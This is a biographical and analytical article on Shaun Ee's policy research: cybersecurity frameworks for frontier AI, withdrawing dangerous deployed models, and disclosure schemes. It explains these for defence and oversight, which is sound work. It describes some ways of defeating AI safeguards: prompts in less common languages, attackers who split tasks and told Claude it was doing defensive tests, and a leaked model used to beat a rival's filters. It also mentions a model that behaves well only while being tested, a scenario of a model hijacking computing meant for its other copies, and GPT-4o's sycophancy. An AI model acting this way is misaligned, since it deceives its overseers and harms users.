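# Shaun Ee: career and research on AI and cybersecurity policy

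## Education and career, from cybersecurity policy to AI

Shaun Ee is a Singaporean policy researcher who works on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI). He started out at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, later coordinated cyber policy in Singapore's government, and then joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies risks from advanced AI. His main work, done at IAPS, is on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. He did nearly all of this work with various colleagues, and their proposals include risk frameworks borrowed from cybersecurity, procedures for restricting or withdrawing a dangerous model after release, and ways to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have.

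Most public information about Ee's life comes from short professional biographies, which agree on the main facts but seldom give dates.

### Washington, Beijing and Singapore

Ee served in the Singapore Armed Forces as a signals operator in an artillery unit, according to his Atlantic Council profile. This was probably his first post, since Singapore conscripts young men, usually before university. He then took a BA at Washington University in St. Louis, where he studied cognitive neuroscience and East African history, subjects also listed on his IAPS staff page. A 2018 author note lists the degree more formally as a BA in philosophy-neuroscience-psychology and international and area studies.

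By September 2018 he was a program assistant at the Atlantic Council, working in two of its programmes. For the Asia Security Initiative he worked on maritime defence in the Indo-Pacific and on relations between the United States and the two Koreas. He rose to assistant director of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, which deals with the geopolitics of cyberspace.

The one publication from those years highlighted in the Council's profile is *Defining Russian Election Interference* (Galante and Ee 2018), which examined the Ukrainian presidential election of 2014, the Brexit referendum and US presidential election of 2016, and the French presidential and German federal elections of 2017. Galante and Ee objected that people used "hacking the vote" loosely to describe very different acts. For each case, they recorded which of six kinds of action took place: breaking into networks, altering votes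 or their count, publishing stolen material, posing as someone else, amplifying a viewpoint, and spreading fabricated content. They also graded the state's involvement. An action was state-directed if officials had sanctioned it, state-encouraged if someone who knew the state's aims could count on approval, and state-aligned if the actor simply meant to help. They classed the interference in Ukraine, the United States and Germany as state-directed, in the Brexit referendum as state-encouraged, and in France, where the head of the national cybersecurity agency had found no conclusive evidence against Russian groups, as state-aligned. They found vote manipulation only in Ukraine, where, four days before polling, hackers deleted key files and shut down the election commission's tallying programs for twenty hours. Some of the entries are less certain than the scheme suggests. In the British case,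 Galante and Ee mark network intrusion as unproven in the summary table but state flatly in the text that Russia targeted the British energy network on referendum day. Laura Galante, a former director of global intelligence at the security company FireEye, was the senior partner, and the Atlantic Council's event page for *Election Interference* calls her "the author".

Ee next took an MA at Peking University's Yenching Academy while remaining a nonresident fellow at the Council. He wrote for TechNode, a publication in Beijing and Shanghai that covers Chinese technology. He also supported CSET Foretell, a Georgetown University project that pooled many people's forecasts about emerging technology and AI for policymakers. His biographies mention no earlier work on AI, and Foretell seems to have been a sideline.

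Ee coordinated cyber policy in Singapore's Smart Nation agency, which sat under the Prime Minister's Office. He probably took the job after his time in Beijing, since the Council's profile covers Beijing but leaves out the government post. The Federation of American Scientists' profile describes the work more narrowly, as coordinating cybersecurity policy for the public sector. If that wording is exact, he worked on defending the state's own systems. None of his biographies explains why he turned to AI, so they don't show whether his later interest in helping defenders came from this job.

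### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

IAPS aims to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI systems. It works partly on what safeguards AI companies should commit to voluntarily, what safeguards technical standards should require, and what governments should regulate. Ee was a researcher there by October 2023, when the institute released a report he and several colleagues had written on applying cybersecurity frameworks to frontier AI.

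He then became a policy and strategy manager on the Policy & Standards team, a title he held in February 2025. He led the institute's dealings with policymakers and industry, and helped choose and steer the team's projects. Later he was a senior researcher on the Frontier Security team. According to his Just Security author page, he researched how AI changes cybersecurity while at IAPS, doing some of this work with the UK government's AI Security Institute, and expanded IAPS's policy outreach in the United States.

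By June 2026 he had left, and Just Security, an online journal of national security law and policy, described him as a consultant on AI policy and cybersecurity. Lawfare's author page for Ee has identical text, so the two pages count as one source, presumably Ee himself. Neither page names a client or employer, and no later position was found.

Both pages also list the Brookings Institution, the Federation of American Scientists and RAND, the American research organisation, among the places where he has published. The Brookings article is easy to find, but the biographies give no title for the RAND work, and searches turn up no RAND publication with his name on it. He may have contributed to something under a collective byline, but that is a guess.

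Ee has worked with three co-authors repeatedly in his work on AI. Joe O'Brien worked with him on all three main IAPS projects: the frameworks report, the paper on responding to incidents after a model's release, and the later report on "differential access", the policy of favouring cyber defenders. Zoe Williams co-wrote the first two. Jam Kraprayoon co-wrote the differential access report and the Brookings article with Ee.

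Lawfare's author page lists Jam Kraprayoon as a senior researcher on the Frontier Security team, where he works on the governance of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human instruction) and the effects of combining advanced cyber abilities with autonomy. Before joining IAPS, he was a program officer at the Asian Productivity Organization and a manager at the Effective Institutions Project. He studied government at the London School of Economics and politics at Oxford.

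### The argument about Southeast Asia

Ee and Kraprayoon's article is part of Brookings' series *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, which aims to counter Western-centric assumptions in AI safety. "Global Majority" refers to the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the West. Kraprayoon also spoke for Southeast Asia at a webinar Brookings (2025) held for the series that February.

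Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) begin *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* by pointing out that a handful of countries decide how the world develops and safeguards AI, largely at exclusive gatherings such as the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. Singapore chaired a session at Bletchley Park, but Thailand and Vietnam were absent. Southeast Asia had nonetheless begun its own work. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had issued a framework of principles for AI governance and a further guide on generative AI. In November 2024, Singapore's AI Safety Institute joined its American and British counterparts in a first pilot of international model testing. Developers had also built a classifier, Typhoon2-Safety, to catch harmful text in Thai.

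The two authors base their case for inclusion more on self-interest than on fairness, since Washington or London could easily ignore a plea for fairness. Their best argument is that a prompt in a less commonly used language can get past safeguards that work in English. People anywhere can type such a prompt, so a developer who tests only in the most widely used languages leaves a weakness that anyone can exploit. The article gives no figures on how often safeguards fail in Thai, Malay or Vietnamese, so the size of the problem is unclear, but the argument does not depend on the exact number.

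Ee and Kraprayoon's other appeal to self-interest concerns organised crime. They cite a UN estimate that hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked, work in Southeast Asian scam centres, and a United States Institute of Peace report that estimated Americans lost 3.5 billion dollars to these groups in 2023. Generative AI helps scammers hold many conversations at once and imitate voices and faces. Agents that could run a whole scam alone would help far more. In one proof of concept, agents completed a scam from start to finish 36% of the time, which the authors called mediocre. That seems too relaxed, because someone who can repeat an attempt thousands of times at little cost does not need a high success rate, and much stronger systems have since replaced the ones tested.

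Ee and Kraprayoon discussed two other kinds of attacker, terrorist groups and states, more briefly. They acknowledged that there was little evidence of terrorist groups using AI directly in operations, though the Islamic State had published a guide to using generative tools securely for propaganda. They worried that cheaper cyberattacks would let less skilled groups target critical infrastructure. Among states they singled out China, which often spies on ASEAN governments through their networks. They judged that AI was then of limited use in cyber operations and advised the region to watch for improvement. That judgement was about the models of early 2025, and their example of a frontier system was OpenAI's o1.

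Local knowledge matters because how dangerous a model is depends on what its users can do with it. To estimate how much a new AI tool would help a criminal group, an evaluator has to know how the group works and what holds it back. A scam compound in Myanmar or Cambodia has its own staffing and constraints, and people who live in the region are best placed to describe them. Many Southeast Asian countries also have fewer cybersecurity resources than North America or Europe, so the same group using the same tool could do more damage there.

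From this follow three lines of work that Ee and Kraprayoon want the region to pursue with the United States and Britain:

- **Evaluation:** the public institutes that test frontier models should bring in regional partners, so that tests of cyber or persuasion abilities reflect how real criminal groups operate.
- **Localisation:** developers should test their safeguards thoroughly in Southeast Asian languages.
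- **Adaptation:** makers of defensive AI, such as tools that scan software for flaws, should fit their products to the region's needs and budgets.

They also ask for credits for computing power, exchanges of doctoral students and senior researchers, and experiments in public consultation. One model for these experiments is a pilot in which vTaiwan, Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute combined the online deliberation platform Polis with language models to map where people agreed on AI governance.

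The plan's weak point is money. Ee and Kraprayoon admit that AI tools are expensive and that public resources in the region are limited, which might deter vendors. They warn that Western companies that fail to adapt may lose the market to local rivals, as Uber lost Southeast Asia to the ride-hailing company Grab. But Grab had millions of paying passengers, while a provincial hospital or small ministry may have no budget for checking its software for flaws, leaving Western and local firms little reason to offer the service. Computing credits would help with the uses Ee and Kraprayoon have in mind, training local models and safety research, but would not pay for a hospital's security.

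## Cybersecurity frameworks applied to frontier AI

Engineers who run dangerous or costly systems often rely on defense-in-depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, published by IAPS on 13 October 2023, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues asked how frontier AI developers could do the same, and looked for answers mainly in cybersecurity.

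To show why one layer is too few, they cite an accident on 23 January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms, and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless. Only the last, a simple low-voltage switch, worked. The accident also shows why layers have to be independent. The loss of the aircraft defeated three mechanisms at once, so the bomb had much less protection than the number of mechanisms suggested.

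Nuclear power is the industry best known for defense-in-depth. Its engineers try to make their layers of defense independent, diverse in design and redundant. The Fukushima disaster showed the danger of layers that can fail together, when one tsunami knocked out the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. Ee and colleagues accept these principles but doubt that the industry's methods would transfer to AI. Reactors come in a few well-understood designs, their accidents tend to follow a known course, and operators can make a plant safe by shutting it down. Engineers can also estimate how often hardware will fail, but this is much harder for an AI model's safeguards.

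Cybersecurity looks more like AI. Its systems change quickly. Once companies moved to cloud computing and remote work, for example, protecting the edge of an office network was no longer enough. Its threats are uncertain, and researchers disclose about 20,000 new vulnerabilities in common software every year. Its adversaries also adapt. Russia-linked hackers infected 18,000 companies through the update process of one supplier, SolarWinds, and Twitter users needed less than a day to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay produce highly offensive messages. Under these conditions, cybersecurity never settled on a single framework, which the authors consider sensible. They borrow three approaches and recommend using them together, because a developer has to know every place that needs a defence before it can decide which places need several.

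The report gives little attention to one drawback of this choice. Although cybersecurity resembles AI, attackers in that field often win, and organisations plan to recover afterwards. That is tolerable for stolen data but much less so for a biological weapon, one of the harms the authors have in mind. They partly address this by suggesting that the most dangerous models may need national security measures, such as disconnecting computers from outside networks.

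### Three ways to look for gaps

The functional approach starts from the tasks an organisation must do to manage risk, whatever the technology or the threat. Ee and colleagues base it on the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), a voluntary guide that the US standards agency NIST released in January 2023. The framework has four functions: Govern (responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk), Map (identifying risks in their context), Measure (assessing and tracking risks) and Manage (prioritising risks and acting on them). NIST divides each function into numbered categories and subcategories, such as Map 1.1.

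NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, so a frontier developer has to decide which parts matter most. The paper uses draft guidance from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, whose priorities include setting limits on acceptable risk, testing models for dangerous capabilities, and checking the results before each major decision to go ahead. The developer then adds several independent measures for each priority. For instance, it could have separate teams analyse how people might misuse a model, then ask someone else to challenge their conclusions.

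This approach is good at catching weaknesses in oversight, staff training and insider security, and strengthening these helps against unforeseen risks. It is worse for judging whether a developer has done enough, because its categories are so general, and it may not reveal how an attacker could get round a defence. Separate teams with the same employer and the same information may also all miss the same thing, much as the Goldsboro mechanisms failed together. Unlike a second switch, a second risk assessment cannot prevent harm unless someone acts on it.

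Ee and his co-authors also wanted a detailed list of measures for frontier AI. In cybersecurity, NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 lists more than 1,000 "controls", or specific safeguards, such as giving users only the access they need for their tasks. Frontier AI had no equivalent, which made it hard to compare companies' precautions.

A lifecycle approach covers a model from conception to use. Ee and colleagues adapt an OECD scheme into six phases: planning and design, data collection, training and alignment (adjusting the model so that it behaves as intended), evaluation, staged deployment, and operation with monitoring. The developer lists the safety and security work required in each phase. The aim is to "shift left", a programming term for tackling problems earlier in development. Early repairs cost less, and some problems start early, as when an attacker poisons the training data.

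Most proposals for AI safety in 2023 dealt with testing a nearly finished model and fixing what the tests found. Ee and his co-authors suggested acting earlier, by filtering research on creating or enhancing pathogens out of the training data, because developers cannot reliably remove knowledge that a model has already learned. They also called for public funding of research into safer designs. Their third idea came from aviation, where the makers of the most critical software must show that the code meets every safety requirement and contains nothing the requirements don't call for. They concede that this would take substantial innovation, and it seems the least promising of their suggestions because it depends on people being able to read the code, which nobody can do with a neural network.

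The lifecycle approach tends to leave out work that belongs to no single phase, such as protection against insiders. It can also lead a developer to overlook what other people do with its model. For example, soon after GPT-4 came out, outside programmers were using it to build autonomous agents. There was also no agreed list of activities for each phase, so a company that adopted the approach in 2023 would have had to write its own.

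A threat-based approach starts with the methods attackers use. The authors model theirs on ATT&CK, a public database run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. In 2023 it described over 300 hacking techniques, grouped under 14 "tactics", or goals, such as reconnaissance and evading defences. Defenders go through the techniques to see which ones their tools would miss, or stage a mock attack in the style of a group they fear. MITRE's ATLAS database covers attacks on machine learning systems in the same way.

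Ee and colleagues wanted to expand ATLAS using two lists. Their "effect on model" list included ways of attacking an AI system, such as tampering with its training data or wording a prompt to get past its safeguards. ATLAS already covered many of these, but its categories came from network intrusion, which often takes a long time, whereas a single message may be enough to subvert a chatbot. Their "effect on world" list included ways of using a model against other people, such as sending targeted phishing emails in bulk or setting agents to find and exploit software flaws. ATLAS had only one broad entry for such misuse. Ee and colleagues also recommended that the US cybersecurity agency CISA use both lists to study how frontier AI could affect the ten most vulnerable "national critical functions" (services such as water and electricity supply), and repeat the study every year or two.

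This approach does little to address harms that involve no attacker, such as mass unemployment, and a full list of attack methods could help attackers. A long catalogue is also hard to turn into defences. The authors cite a 2020 survey of security professionals at 325 companies in Britain, the United States and Australia, in which only 57% found ATT&CK helpful for finding gaps in their security tools. But the 57% is a share of all respondents, and only 81% of the companies used ATT&CK, so the share among users could be as high as 70%. Part of the problem was compatibility, with 45% complaining that ATT&CK did not work well with their security tools. The authors advise developers to start with the functional approach, mainly because NIST and the Berkeley researchers had already done much of the work.

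### The gap analysis of the July 2023 commitments

To show the frameworks in use, Ee and colleagues applied them to the voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House in July 2023. They left out the threat-based approach, for which there was too little material, and one commitment that was too general to assess. They sorted the other seven like this:

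| Commitment | NIST AI RMF function | Lifecycle phase |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing inside and outside the company before release | Govern, Map, Measure | Evaluation |
| Sharing information on safety practices and attempts to defeat safeguards | Govern | Several |
| Protecting models from theft by hackers and insiders | None | Several |
| Ways for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities | Measure | Operation and monitoring |
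| Marking AI-generated content | Govern, Measure, Manage | Evaluation |
| Public reports on capabilities and limits | Govern, Map | Staged deployment |
| Research on risks to society | Govern, Map | Planning and design |

The companies' commitments address Map and Measure well, missing only one category of each. Their coverage of Govern is uneven. The companies promised to share information with one another and the public, but said little about internal arrangements such as clear responsibilities and accountable leaders. The commitments barely address Manage, the function under which a company acts on what it has learned.

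The most important gap was that the companies promised extensive testing but did not commit to basing release decisions on the results. A company could have discovered that its model helped people build weapons, reported this and released the model anyway without breaking its promise to test. The authors proposed that companies use test results to decide whether to go ahead, and that they settle beforehand how much risk they would accept. The lifecycle approach similarly showed that the commitments focused on evaluation, with little about design or training data and not enough about monitoring and incident response after release.

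The authors admit that their sorting is rough. They treat a category as covered if a commitment touches any part of it. They also call Manage absent, although they file the marking of AI-generated content partly under it, and they list Govern 2 as a gap, although they file security testing partly there. Neither inconsistency weakens the point about release decisions, which rests on the wording of the commitments. A bigger limitation is that this exercise, their only worked example, measures breadth but not depth. They chose not to assess whether any area had several independent defences because the commitments were brief and the field was young.

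### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Several of the report's recommendations resemble current practice. NIST, MITRE and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, were already working on these problems in 2023, so the resemblance is not evidence that the report influenced them.

The clearest change is in how companies decide whether to release a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member company has published a framework for managing severe risks. These frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a model that crosses one needs further safeguards or faces limits on its development or release. For cyber risk, most companies use some version of two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it would let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second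 if it could run an entire attack by itself.

This supplies the link that was missing in July 2023, but defines it loosely. Several companies promise to act if a model gives attackers "significant" or "material" help, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on what such words mean, so each company decides for itself whether its model has reached the threshold. The thresholds also deal mostly with unskilled attackers, though skilled and well-funded groups may be able to do the most harm.

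The Forum recommends analysing threats with ATT&CK, as Ee and colleagues at IAPS did, but also with the "kill chain", which describes an attack as a fixed series of steps. Ee and colleagues had thought the kill chain too simple, because real attackers skip steps and return to earlier ones. However, the Forum mainly aims to find the step where AI would help an attacker most, and a simplified sequence may be good enough for that.

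"Shifting left" is less evident in the Frontier Model Forum's work. Its *Publications* page lists guidance on capability assessments, mitigations, third-party assessments, security for AI agents and incident response. Most of this belongs to the later phases of development, and no title on the list suggests the detailed lifecycle model that the IAPS authors hoped the Forum would produce.

A catalogue of controls is also still some way off. NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI through "overlays", selections of controls tailored to particular uses. It plans to cover five uses in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project, including one set of controls for AI developers. The project's name follows a September 2026 executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". NIST issued a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive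 AI in January 2026, but by late October it had listed no finished overlay. Even the complete set would meet only part of the recommendation, because the overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They could help prevent model theft, but they probably wouldn't stop a paying customer from using a model to design a pathogen.

NIST has made more progress on a cybersecurity profile for AI, a guide to applying its general Cybersecurity Framework. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The choice of framework makes sense because, in the gap analysis, protection against theft was the only commitment that had no place in the AI RMF. NIST now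 calls the document the *Cyber SI Profile*, and in November 2026 its page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

MITRE has moved faster. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project begun in 2024 with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, along with over 20 case studies and new material on AI agents. MITRE now updates the database every month. Users can also filter techniques by maturity, which makes it easier to decide what to deal with first. In February MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to analyse attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these may stop several attacks, so the method offers a way to narrow the catalogue to a short list of priorities. Cunningham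 and Dotter do not mention reorganising the categories to suit machine learning specialists, which the IAPS authors had also wanted.

Work on "effect on world" has concentrated on cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity to the techniques in ATT&CK. Everything they recorded fitted an existing category. But the most dangerous users stood out for using AI agents to link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next without a person's help, and ATT&CK had no entry for this. A new version of ATT&CK that October added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and techniques that use AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Ee and colleagues had wanted a catalogue that also covered disinformation and weapons research, which are outside ATT&CK's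 scope.

They had also advised the owners of such a catalogue to consider keeping it within a trusted group. ATT&CK is public, but members of the Frontier Model Forum privately share some information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI, under a March 2025 agreement described in the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. This keeps sensitive details away from attackers, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how complete the companies' shared knowledge is.

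## Restricting or withdrawing a dangerous model after release

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) described how a developer can limit or withdraw a model that people are already using. They call any such step a deployment correction, from blocking one user to shutting the model down. They had just published this proposal when they and other colleagues pointed out how little the July 2023 commitments covered incident response.

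Testing before release can miss dangers for several reasons. Methods for assessing models were immature in 2023, and nobody can test every use of a general-purpose system. Some harms appear only when a model interacts with other software or a determined attacker. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Other dangers arise only after release. Outside programmers can make a model more capable by connecting it to tools or building an agent around it, which may take far less time than the months needed to train a new one. The developer's own small updates add to the risk if it tests them less thoroughly than the original model.

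### From blocking one user to shutdown

O'Brien and his co-authors sort the corrections into five groups, which a developer can combine:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Blocking particular people or groups; admitting only an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Capping the number of prompts, outputs, users or applications |
| Restrictions on capabilities | Filtering outputs; shortening the text a model can process at once; limiting its autonomy |
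| Restrictions on uses | Banning high-stakes applications; offering only narrow versions; cutting off tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market; cutting the power; destroying it; barring its return until an independent review |

The order runs only roughly from mild to severe. Switching to an approved list, for example, is in the first group but locks out almost everyone. Matching the correction to the threat matters more. A filter suits pathogen designs, where a single answer could be disastrous, while a cap on outputs suits disinformation, which does harm through volume. Some corrections are also weaker than they sound. Training a model to avoid dangerous answers, for instance, does not remove the underlying capability.

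### The response process

The procedure for using these tools follows NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents. O'Brien and colleagues would give much of the work to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors an organisation's systems, usually around the clock. The SOC would analyse records of how people use the model and gather threat intelligence, or information about what attackers are doing elsewhere. For an AI developer, this includes new ways of getting past safeguards.

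In the first stage, **preparation**, the developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe and decides in advance what evidence would trigger which response. In the paper's example, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by similar means. Managers then hold an emergency meeting and decide to let only safety-critical customers keep the model, while everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer has fixed the problem. A written plan names who can make each decision. Some responses have to be automatic, because nobody can take back a pathogen design once a user has read it. For the rest, the paper suggests considering shared authority, as at Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

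**Monitoring and analysis** draws on repeated tests, scans of prompts and outputs, user complaints and news reports. Analysts separate real incidents from authorised security tests and false alarms, then pass serious cases to the director of the security operations centre (SOC) and the company's chief information security officer. Too many false alarms cause "alert fatigue", a familiar cybersecurity problem in which staff stop treating alerts as emergencies.

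**Execution** consists of containment, which limits the immediate damage, for instance by disabling an account, and remediation, which deals with the cause, perhaps by retraining the model. Meanwhile the company alerts government agencies and any developers whose models may share the fault, and moves critical customers to backup systems.

**Recovery and follow-up** covers whether the model should return to service at all. The paper recommends an extremely high bar for restoring any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with outside testers checking the repair. The company also investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

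One of the paper's invented scenarios shows how hard it is to choose a good trigger. A model gains computing power by hijacking requests meant for other copies of itself, so customers receive irrelevant answers. An automatic limit cuts off all but essential customers once users have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The SOC's leader later shuts the model down completely without waking the chief executive, which seems a sensible use of delegated authority. The 3% limit is less sensible, because people see only about a tenth of the bad answers and the rest go straight to other software. If the limit counts all answers, about 30% must be wrong before it takes effect, even if everyone who sees a bad answer complains.

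### Two cases from 2025

O'Brien and his co-authors had in mind catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths. No catastrophe of that size has tested their scheme, but two smaller incidents illustrate parts of it.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into about thirty companies and government agencies and succeeded in a few cases. Over ten days Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

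This was close to the 2023 procedure. A dedicated threat intelligence team did the work, and Anthropic afterwards improved its automatic detection of cyber misuse and began building early-warning tools. Containment came too late for the organisations already breached. The attackers had divided the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests, so they were detected only because their activity was sustained. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, often several a second. A cap on request frequency might have slowed it, though it would also have restricted some legitimate heavy users.

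Blocking users also works only where a developer can see them. According to *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on the company's own platform.

The second case was a rollback, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's replies. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according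 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update could have reached many people even in five days.

Under the scheme, the new system prompt was containment and the rollback dealt with the cause. Preparation was the weak stage. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trial users liked it. In its review afterwards, the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and promised to let such behavioural problems block future launches.

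This was about as easy as a withdrawal can be, because OpenAI could return customers to the version they had been using the week before with little disruption. If the danger had been in the underlying model, every recent version might have shared it.

### Customers, competitors and open weights

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model, after three days. Neither had been out long enough for many businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues expected withdrawals to become harder as customers built models into their products, and thought that a shutdown in some industries could lead to deaths. They recommended that developers agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers beforehand, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. They also recommended that contracts allow for emergency withdrawals, and suggested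 that refunds or credits could reduce customers' losses.

This is a good answer for customers who maintain a fallback. The paper acknowledges that some won't, and that even a modest correction can break a product. For example, if a developer reduces how much text its model can process, longer prompts stop working. A company can also fall back on human operators only if it still employs them.

Commercial pressure is harder to address. A cautious company that withdraws its model may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and the prospect of correcting a model later may tempt companies to release it too soon. Ee and his co-authors suggest coordination through the Frontier Model Forum, penalties for companies that fail to act, and perhaps an international agreement. They also mention a mutual insurance club, like those shipowners use, to cover some of a member's losses when it has to pull a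 model. Such a club could pay for a week's lost revenue but could hardly make up for the permanent loss of customers. They list the incentive problem among their questions for further research.

The scheme does not cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The authors call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for these models, and the same applies to stolen models. To avoid this situation, they mainly recommend that developers keep control of access, protect their models from theft and find other ways for outside researchers to study them.

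Once a model's weights are public, cloud companies become the last point of control. Most large-scale AI use runs on rented data centres, according to an appendix that draws on unpublished work by the researcher Lennart Heim. The data centres' owners could check the identity of big customers, trace a harmful model to whoever is running it and switch it off, much as hosting companies take down illegal drug markets. That might stop a large disinformation campaign, but it would do little to stop someone who runs a model on their own hardware and needs only a few answers about a pathogen.

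Open weights can also make a closed model less safe. In another of the paper's scenarios, people use a leaked model to devise prompts that defeat a competitor's filters, and the competitor has to withdraw its better protected model.

### Warning the government before an incident

Correcting one company's model does not remove the same ability from a rival's next model, so hospitals, utilities and government agencies may need time to prepare. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (June 2024), O'Brien, Ee and four colleagues proposed a way to warn them. A dual-use capability, such as finding flaws in software, can be used for both protection and attack. They interviewed 66 experts and adapted a cybersecurity practice in which a person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before the public hears of it.

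Their plan has three roles. "Finders" discover a capability, and include developers' staff, hired testers, government evaluators and independent researchers. They report to a "coordinator", preferably a federal office, which sorts the reports and sends the important ones to "defenders", meaning the agencies, AI companies and other organisations that can act on them. Each kind of threat would have a lead agency. For the most severe threats, responsibility would pass to the President and the National Security Council.

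In the authors' cyber scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer informs the coordinator, which alerts the cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA confirms the result while the developer tightens its security, and then CISA and the developer use the model to find flaws that need repair. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve almost nothing. This outcome depends on operators repairing the flaws in time, and the reporting system can only give them a head start.

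*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) is a memo for the Federation of American Scientists that condenses the plan. It calls for Congress to require reporting for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which would affect only a few companies. Reports would include the results of all tests for dual-use capabilities, the safeguards in place and the computing power used, but not the model's design, training data or training methods, which thieves might want. The longer paper had left the choice of coordinating agency open, but the memo proposes the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, with 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

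Kraprayoon and his co-authors focus on capabilities because incident reports usually come after the harm. Deciding what to report is difficult. Many of the experts interviewed for the longer paper found existing definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague, and Kraprayoon and his co-authors worry that companies would then report far too much or far too little. They suggest a shared scale like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts them by the action needed, from "Track" to "Act". Several experts also warned that danger could build up through small improvements, each too minor to prompt an alarm.

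The plan built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required some developers to report test results. The memo warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A coordinator is still needed, and Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a similar centre to receive reports of flaws in AI systems and pass them to the companies concerned. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that government and industry have no established channel for sharing information on biological risks.

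### Reporting duties in California and New York

Two states now have reporting laws, but both focus on incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Such incidents include a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

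From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours, CIO Dive reported. Both states require warning within 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. The difference between the ordinary deadlines matters because AI incidents can be short. OpenAI withdrew its update two days after recognising the problem, so under California's limit officials might first hear of a similar incident almost two weeks after it ended.

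They might not hear of it at all. Anthropic reported stolen data but no deaths or billion-dollar losses, and OpenAI reported no injuries, so neither of the 2025 cases would clearly have met California's definition. A test showing that a model could help someone build a weapon would not clearly have met it either, though Ee and his co-authors wanted developers to report such results.

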